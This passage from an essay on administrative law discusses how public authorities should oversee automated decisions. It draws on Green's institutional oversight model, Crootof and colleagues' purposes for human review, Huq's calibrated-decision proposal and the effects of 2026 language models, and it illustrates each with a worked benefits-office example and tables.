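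Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which puts the burden on the authority before it uses the system. In the first stage, the authority writes a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judging by open and rigorous tests:

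| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm does most or all of the work | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the report must also show that they can. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who will use the system, and monitoring after launch.

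In the second stage, the authority publishes the report and waits for democratic approval. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report for discussion at an open meeting and then get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could adapt the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

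To do all this, public bodies would first have to know which systems they have. In the Federal Court of Australia's *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, Justice Perry points out that there is no effective way to track automated decision-making in government. In New South Wales, the ombudsman had to commission a report to find out which tools were in use.

The testing is practical for a large authority. The benefits office's seeded-error test used 400 extra files. If two officials each spend 25 minutes establishing the right answer in each file, and a reviewer then spends 25 minutes on it during the test, the work takes 500 hours. That is a third of one official's working year, while the reviews themselves take 12 officials. A town with 300 applications a year could not run the test alone, because it would have only about 45 recommended refusals in which to hide the planted errors.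 But towns that use the same software could share one test and check their own staffing separately.

Democratic approval is harder to rely on. Australia's elected government wanted Robodebt, and a council can read an accurate report about a harsh system and approve it anyway. Such a report might still have helped in Australia. A trial of income averaging on 100 people with irregular earnings would have produced false debts immediately, and publishing the results would have made the scheme much harder to defend.

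Developers also keep changing the software after an assembly's single vote. Miller (2023), the ombudsman of New South Wales, stresses ongoing monitoring as well as careful design. *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (Australian Public Law, 2025), a comment on Yee-Fui Ng's book about automated government, highlights managerial controls inside agencies. To combine both approaches, the council could approve a minimum standard and a range of permitted changes, and a named manager would have to stop the system if it fell below that standard in later tests.

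Green's evidence against reviewers is strong but incomplete. The hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and a later study found that a good chatbot made caseworkers much more accurate. Such varied results support Green's proposal to demand evidence from each authority more strongly than they support assuming in advance that its reviewers will fail.

### Giving the person a defined job

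An authority cannot test whether reviewers do their job unless someone has defined that job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, find that policymakers rarely define it. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which a legislator notices a weakness in the machine, adds a person and expects the strengths of both to combine.

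Combining people with automated systems can create new kinds of failure. In 2017 the American destroyer *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its navigation system could transfer steering between stations, but the notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering.

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a person can serve. Here they are applied to the benefits office, with a possible check for each:

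| Purpose | What the person does | How the office could check |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Notices that February's pay includes arrears | A seeded-error test |
| Resilience | Keeps payments going when the system fails | A practice shutdown |
| Justifying | Gives reasons for a refusal | Applicants can name the point they would dispute |
| Dignity | Listens to the applicant and responds | Applicants say that someone heard them |
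| Accountability | Answers for a decision or a rule | Records show that this person could have changed it |
| Standing in | Shows that a required check took place | Logs show that the check was real |
| Friction | Slows the process down | A fault comes to light before thousands of letters go out |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software could replace | The number of posts |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | Applicants can complete the form |

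Legislators usually intend human review to correct errors. In Michigan's fraud system, 44% of the fraud findings that a person reviewed were still wrong, compared with 93% of those the system made alone. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not measure how much reviewers helped. But reviewers who confirm false accusations this often are not an adequate safeguard. After a lawsuit, the state nevertheless promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

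Error counts do not measure dignity or accountability. Suppose a man is correctly refused a benefit because his income is over the limit. An official phones him, listens to his account of a difficult year, explains the refusal and mentions another benefit. The call does not change the decision or make the office more accurate, but many people would want a public authority to work this way. A legislature may reasonably pay for it even if a machine would make the same decision for less.

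The purpose also determines where the person should be. A reviewer who reads files at a screen may correct errors but does little for the applicant's dignity, because the two never meet. The office needs someone on the phone or at the counter to protect dignity, and it needs to record who approved the income rule to ensure accountability. If it expects one overworked reviewer to serve all these purposes, it will probably achieve none of them well.

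Authorities could use the list as an excuse. An office whose reviewers catch hardly any errors could say that they were there for the applicants' dignity. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser ask in *Strange Loops* whether it matters if people only appear to be involved in a decision. It surely does in a benefits office, where an applicant who receives a signed letter may believe that someone considered the case. If nobody did, the signature has misled the applicant and may discourage an objection.

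The office can reduce this risk by recording each purpose and its check before the system starts, and by not letting success at one purpose make up for failure at another. It should also look for conflicts between them. For example, someone who will be blamed for every mistaken payment may be reluctant to use discretion generously.

Crootof and colleagues want legislators to regulate the person and the machine as one system, drawing on experience with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They take no position on whether to hand decisions to machines and admit that they generally cannot agree among themselves.

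### Preferring a well-tested system

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Aziz Huq (not Samiul Huq, who wrote about the *Tameside* duty) concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision. The first is that people might decide more accurately overall. The second is that individuals have an interest in taking part and being given reasons. The third is that a machine's decision might lack proper reasoning or attention to the individual. The fourth is that automated decisions might harm people other than the applicant.

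In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese discusses the article and argues that people should instead insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Coglianese also suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for decisions by AI. Woods goes further in *Robophobia* and treats much of the present preference as a harmful bias, because people routinely choose humans over machines that perform better.

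Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average. Of 1,000 applicants scored as 80% likely to be ineligible, about 800 should turn out to be ineligible. Huq's standard also covers due process and privacy, according to the blog Notice & Comment.

It needs to be broader, because a score can be perfectly calibrated on average and still treat one group badly. The other 200 applicants in this example are eligible and could all have irregular wages. An office that refused everyone with this score would wrongly refuse all of them. A right to a calibrated decision would help the cleaner only if the office also had to test the system separately for people like her.

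Huq is also sceptical of individual appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that mainly wealthy parents contest their children's low but correct grades, and that human reviewers wrongly raise some of them, which could increase the number of wrong grades. The same can happen in the benefits office. Suppose 99 of its 1,500 requests for review concern wrong refusals, and officials correct them all. Total errors still rise if officials wrongly reverse more than about 7% of the other 1,401 decisions. Huq therefore wants review to cover the whole system's performance as well as single cases. That is sensible, but it doesn't justify abolishing appeals, since a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a mistaken grant, and objections also reveal faults.

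Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the general argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They think it neglects the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Huq and Coglianese can reply that they do not assume machines are better, and that an authority should use machines only where they are.

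Comparing the errors made with and without human review works best when a decision has a right answer that someone can check. A benefits office could have the software, officials alone, and officials using the software each decide the same closed files, then compare their errors. With 500 files, it could distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, but not from one of 4%. Decisions about permits on humanitarian grounds may have no agreed right answer. A test could still show that officials treat similar people differently, but not that the system's choice was better.

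### What the models of 2026 change

When Coglianese wrote, ChatGPT's passing the American bar exam was still notable. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, which weakens some arguments for human decisions. A current model can read the cleaner's wage records and letter, work out that €2,400 of her February pay is arrears, and draft a question to her employer. Ponce Solé thought machines could not make this kind of informed guess. Software can now also consider circumstances that the form has no box for.

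Better models help especially with files that nobody reads. A model could compare the benefits office's 158,000 unread approvals with the wage records and pass the doubtful ones to an official. This wouldn't take a decision away from anyone, and it could find underpaid people who don't know they should object.

A more capable model does less to prevent wrong decisions that have other causes. If the office instructs it to follow the manual, it will still refuse the cleaner. It may detect that the manual conflicts with the statute, but someone with authority still has to change the rule. Confidentiality rules may also prevent an office from using the strongest model. Good results in exams or research therefore do not replace testing on the office's own files with the version it will use.

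As the software improves, checking every output also becomes a poorer use of officials' time. This strengthens the case for automating calculations and having officials work on hearings, hard cases and the rules instead. It does not settle who should exercise discretion, because the arguments from legitimacy and accountability do not depend on how well the software performs.

In *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an October post on Australian public law, Boughey (2026) considers many of AI's effects overwhelmingly positive but reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If applicants' use of chatbots raised the benefits office's requests for review from 1,500 to 6,000 a year, and each took an hour, the office would need four officials to handle them instead of one. An authority that relies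 on review on request should plan for more requests rather than discourage them, because some would come from people who could never have written an objection themselves.

Boughey also mentions concerns about "cognitive surrender", in which students who leave their work to language models fail to develop skills in research, writing and critical thinking. If the same happens to new officials, an authority could gradually lose the people who can check its system or take over when it fails. Concerns about students do not prove that this will happen, but an office could guard against it by having officials decide some cases without the software.

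### Matching the safeguard to the decision

Ponce Solé proposes that when an authority supervises AI, the cost of its care should at least equal the probability of harm multiplied by the severity of that harm, or *c* = *p* × *D*. In the benefits office, 5% of the recommended refusals are wrong. If each wrong refusal costs the applicant €2,400, the expected harm is €120 per recommended refusal, or €3.6 million a year. A 25-minute review at €40 an hour costs about €17, so the office can easily justify it.

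The formula does not show which safeguard works best. Reviewing all 30,000 recommended refusals costs €500,000 a year and, if reviewers catch 40% of the errors, saves 600 people a total of €1.44 million. Suppose correcting the income rule costs a one-time €20,000. Reviewers already help 120 of the 300 people the rule wrongly affects each year, so correcting it would save the other 180 a total of €432,000 a year. The office should correct the rule first and then decide how much review it still needs.

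Most authorities will have to combine the approaches, since a single benefit can involve a calculation, a risk score and a judgement about hardship.

| Kind of decision | Approach that fits best | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation from reliable data, such as the amount of a standard benefit | A well-tested system decides, with random checks and human review on request | Lower error rates than officials on the same files, including for people with unusual circumstances |
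| A refusal under a fixed rule, where the law requires a hearing | An official with a defined job hears the applicant and can change the result | A seeded-error test, and records showing that the official answered the applicant's points |
| A decision that relies on a prediction, such as a fraud score | Institutional oversight before launch, then officials who can check the score against other facts | Trials showing that officials decide better with the score than without it, with results for different groups |
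| A choice that the law leaves open, such as help in cases of hardship | Reserved for people, with software gathering the documents | Proof that officials have time to hear applicants, and comparisons of how they treat similar cases |
| A decision with severe effects that are hard to reverse, such as removal from the country | Reserved for people, with institutional oversight of any software they use | Everything needed for a choice that the law leaves open, plus published tests of the software's influence on officials |
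| A new scheme that affects many people at once, such as automated debt recovery | Institutional oversight, with democratic approval of the rules themselves | A legal opinion and a trial on real past cases, both published before the first letter goes out |
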